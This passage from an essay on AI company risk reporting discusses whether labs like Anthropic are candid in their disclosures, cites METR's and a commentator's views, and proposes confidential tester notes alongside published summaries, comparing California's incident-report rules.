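The objection about candour is harder to test, because nobody can count what people chose not to write. METR's worry about discouraging future invitations shows that the pressure is real. Anthropic's reports are evidence on the other side, since the company disclosed the gap in its filters and lowered its opinion of its own earlier report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) was at first sceptical of these documents but came to think they revealed alarming facts that Anthropic could have kept quiet. thezvi still cautions that Anthropic might be leaving out the worst. One company's voluntary disclosures also can't show how a more reluctant company would behave under a legal duty.

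Much of the conflict disappears if different readers see different records. A tester who notices something odd could write a blunt note for colleagues and a confidential outside reviewer, while the company publishes the number of such notes and how often it stopped work. California already does something similar with incident reports. They are exempt from its public records law, but from 2027 the state must publish anonymised summaries of them.

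If employees fear that written records might be used against them, they will raise their doubts in conversations or in disappearing messages. Investigators will then have no written record to show when the staff stopped worrying about a problem.
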